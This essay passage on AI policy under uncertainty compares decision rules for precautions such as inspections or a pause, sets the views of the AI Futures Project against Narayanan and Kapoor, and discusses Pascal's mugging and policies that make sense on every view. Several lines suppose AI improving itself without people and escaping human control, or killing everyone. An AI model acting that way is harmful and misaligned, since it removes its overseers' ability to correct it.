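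The lack of a decisive objection isn't enough to support this conclusion, because plenty of silly ideas also lack one. The probability must also be more than negligible, and Williams's evidence about the pace of AI progress makes that hard to deny. Under the decision rule, a sceptic would have to be more than 99% sure that superintelligence won't arrive by 2036 to reject the inspections above, but only 76% sure to reject the pause.

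The AI Futures Project compares today's sceptics to some of the people who wrote about COVID-19 in early March 2020. The economist Tyler Cowen described two camps at the time. "Growthers" extrapolated the rising number of cases, while "base-raters" pointed out that the world rarely changes very quickly. The base-raters' rule was sensible, but they were badly wrong about COVID-19. The AI Futures Project admits that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. It objects to people who are very unsure whether something is safe but act as if they were certain it was.

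It adds that a distant danger can still deserve preparation now. For example, doctors who prescribed antibiotics too freely decades ago left today's patients with resistant bacteria. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a date of 2060 means preparation can wait, although preparations made so early are more likely to be wrong.

### The case against calculating

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of making policy. They argue that forecasters have neither a useful reference class for AI risk nor a precise model of it, so their estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are just as uncertain, and may be the opposite of what its supporters intend. They also think that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

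They are right about the costly precaution, where changing one invented number reversed the answer, but they are less convincing about cheap ones. A government that refuses to estimate a probability still has to decide whether to pay for inspections, and if it doesn't pay, it acts as if the probability were too low to justify them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large trials to draw on either, so, like the government, they had to rely on rough judgement.

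The AI Futures Project also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of applying their standard selectively, because they want governments to act against the erosion of social trust, which nobody can model precisely.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks, instead of calculation, along with policies that do no harm if their assumptions turn out to be false. They also want governments to reduce the uncertainty by paying for research and requiring companies to report how people use AI and where it fails. They cite the asteroid YR4 as an example of uncertainty that research can remove. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question.

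The asteroid YR4 is a good model for AI policy and fits the decision rule well. When its chance of hitting Earth was 2%, pointing more telescopes at it was obviously worthwhile, but launching a mission to deflect it would have been premature.

Better evidence could settle the argument over the pause. For example, AI would have a 50% chance of passing the earlier test of whether it can choose research directions as well as top researchers if superintelligence is near, and a 5% chance if it isn't. A pass would raise the sympathetic observer's estimate from 36% to 85% and the sceptic's from 11% to 55%. A fail would lower them to 23% and 6%. With a threshold of 25%, the two observers disagree about the pause today, but they would both support it after a pass and both oppose it after a fail.

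Waiting for the test makes sense only if there would still be time to act on the result. For the sympathetic observer, pausing now is worth $2.2 trillion on average (0.36 × 20 − 5). Waiting, and pausing only after a pass, is worth about $2.5 trillion, because it usually avoids the cost of an unnecessary pause. That advantage disappears if there is more than about a 9% chance that the later pause would come too late to help. Expecting superintelligence in 2028 is therefore a consistent reason to reject "let's find out first", though expecting it in 2035 mostly isn't.

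### Whether the date is the right thing to argue about

In November 2026, Smith expressed growing doubt that people worried about AI safety were having the right discussion. They argue about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion, but AI could do terrible damage without one.

In Smith and Naam's *AI biosecurity* (2026), Smith's greatest worry is that someone could use AI to design a virus that kills people on purpose, whereas natural viruses kill by accident. Smith compares the human body to computer code, with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Naam doubts that an intelligence explosion is imminent, so the concern doesn't depend on expecting one.

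Smith is right that many precautions are worth taking without knowing when superintelligence will arrive. A stockpile of good masks would be useful against an engineered virus in 2028 or a natural one in 2045. But the date matters for expensive measures like the pause, and for choosing between precautions that take different amounts of time to put in place. For example, a new agency that needs six years to hire its experts wouldn't be ready in time for a danger expected in two years.

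Predicting superintelligence too early is also harmful, partly because people who hear several false alarms may ignore a true one. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) recalls that loud safety debates in 2023 and 2024 put the future of open-source AI in doubt, and that the main risks people warned about did not appear when predicted.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Under the rule p > C/L, the threshold approaches zero as L grows, so a large enough disaster would seem to justify any precaution. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an astronomical reward. You don't believe the promise, but the stranger can keep raising the reward until the calculation favors handing over your wallet.

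*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. Bostrom calculated that even if this estimate had only a 1% chance of being correct, reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth vastly more than saving a billion people. On those numbers, almost any sacrifice would be justified if it had even a tiny chance of reducing the risk.

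The usual reply is that the probabilities are not tiny for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* calls the claimed probabilities of disaster "very far from tiny". In a September 2026 post quoted in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The sceptic in the worked example gives superintelligence an 11% chance. The calculations above also don't count future lives.

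This reply is sound about the danger, but it doesn't cover every precaution against it. Even if superintelligence had a 30% chance of arriving, a particular petition might have only a one in a billion chance of making any difference. Multiplying that tiny chance by trillions of future lives would be Pascal's mugging again. Supporters of a precaution should be able to say how it would reduce the risk and roughly by how much.

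Some philosophers would change the rule itself. One proposal treats probabilities below a cut-off as zero, although any cut-off is arbitrary. *Exceeding Expectations* proposes *stochastic dominance* instead. One option dominates another if, for every level of success, it is at least as likely to reach or exceed that level, and for at least one level it is more likely to. This rule is less demanding than maximising the average, so it often leaves a person free to refuse the mugger. It would rarely forbid a modest precaution against a danger with an 11% probability.

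### What makes sense on every view

Much of what governments are considering is modest enough to be worth doing whether or not one expects superintelligence. In *The Three AI Pills* (2026), Mowshowitz, who does expect it, argues that nearly all the measures under serious discussion in August were worthwhile for anyone who expected AI to keep improving substantially, and that only more drastic steps, such as an international pause, depended on expecting superintelligence. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", and the shared list in Asterisk includes several of the same policies.

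| Action | If superintelligence is near | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators access to unreleased models and internal data | Governments learn early whether AI research is accelerating | Customers and regulators get more reliable information |
| Protect whistleblowers and require companies to report serious incidents | Staff can warn the public about a model it has never seen | Companies find it harder to hide ordinary failures |
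| Strengthen defences against pandemics and cyberattacks | A dangerous AI, or someone using one, has fewer easy targets | The same defences work against criminals and natural diseases |
| Hire technical experts in government | Officials can respond within weeks | Officials write better rules for hospitals, banks and schools |
| Fund research on AI risks and on how people use AI | Developers have better safeguards before they need them | Policy follows evidence instead of headlines |

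People whose main concern is national security give similar advice. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy from RAND, an American think tank, in which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. It includes better monitoring of advanced AI, ways to verify international agreements, and emergency plans. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes another RAND strategy, which would concentrate on avoiding disaster whichever course AI takes, without racing towards AGI or restricting progress.

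Both camps may also support a more specific rule that requires people to stay involved in AI research. Narayanan doubts that automating research tasks will lead to an intelligence explosion, but thinks that AI improving itself without any people involved could upset the balance that keeps humans in control. He considers that process a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a model uses. The rule would change little for companies if he is right that research needs people anyway, and if he is wrong, it would apply where the danger is greatest.

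The same reasoning applies to personal decisions. Learning to use current AI tools well is useful on all three views. Emptying a pension because superintelligence will soon make everyone rich or dead is a bad bet even for the sympathetic observer, who still sees a 64% chance that superintelligence won't arrive before 2037.

The two sides disagree about policies that would help in one future and hurt in another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition between AI companies and the release of models that anyone can download, so that no single company or flaw can do too much damage. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. The AI Futures Project doubts that a government could change course quickly once powerful AI had spread, just as sanctions are harder to tighten across thousands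 of cryptocurrencies than across a few large banks. For these policies, the probability that superintelligence is near does matter, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.
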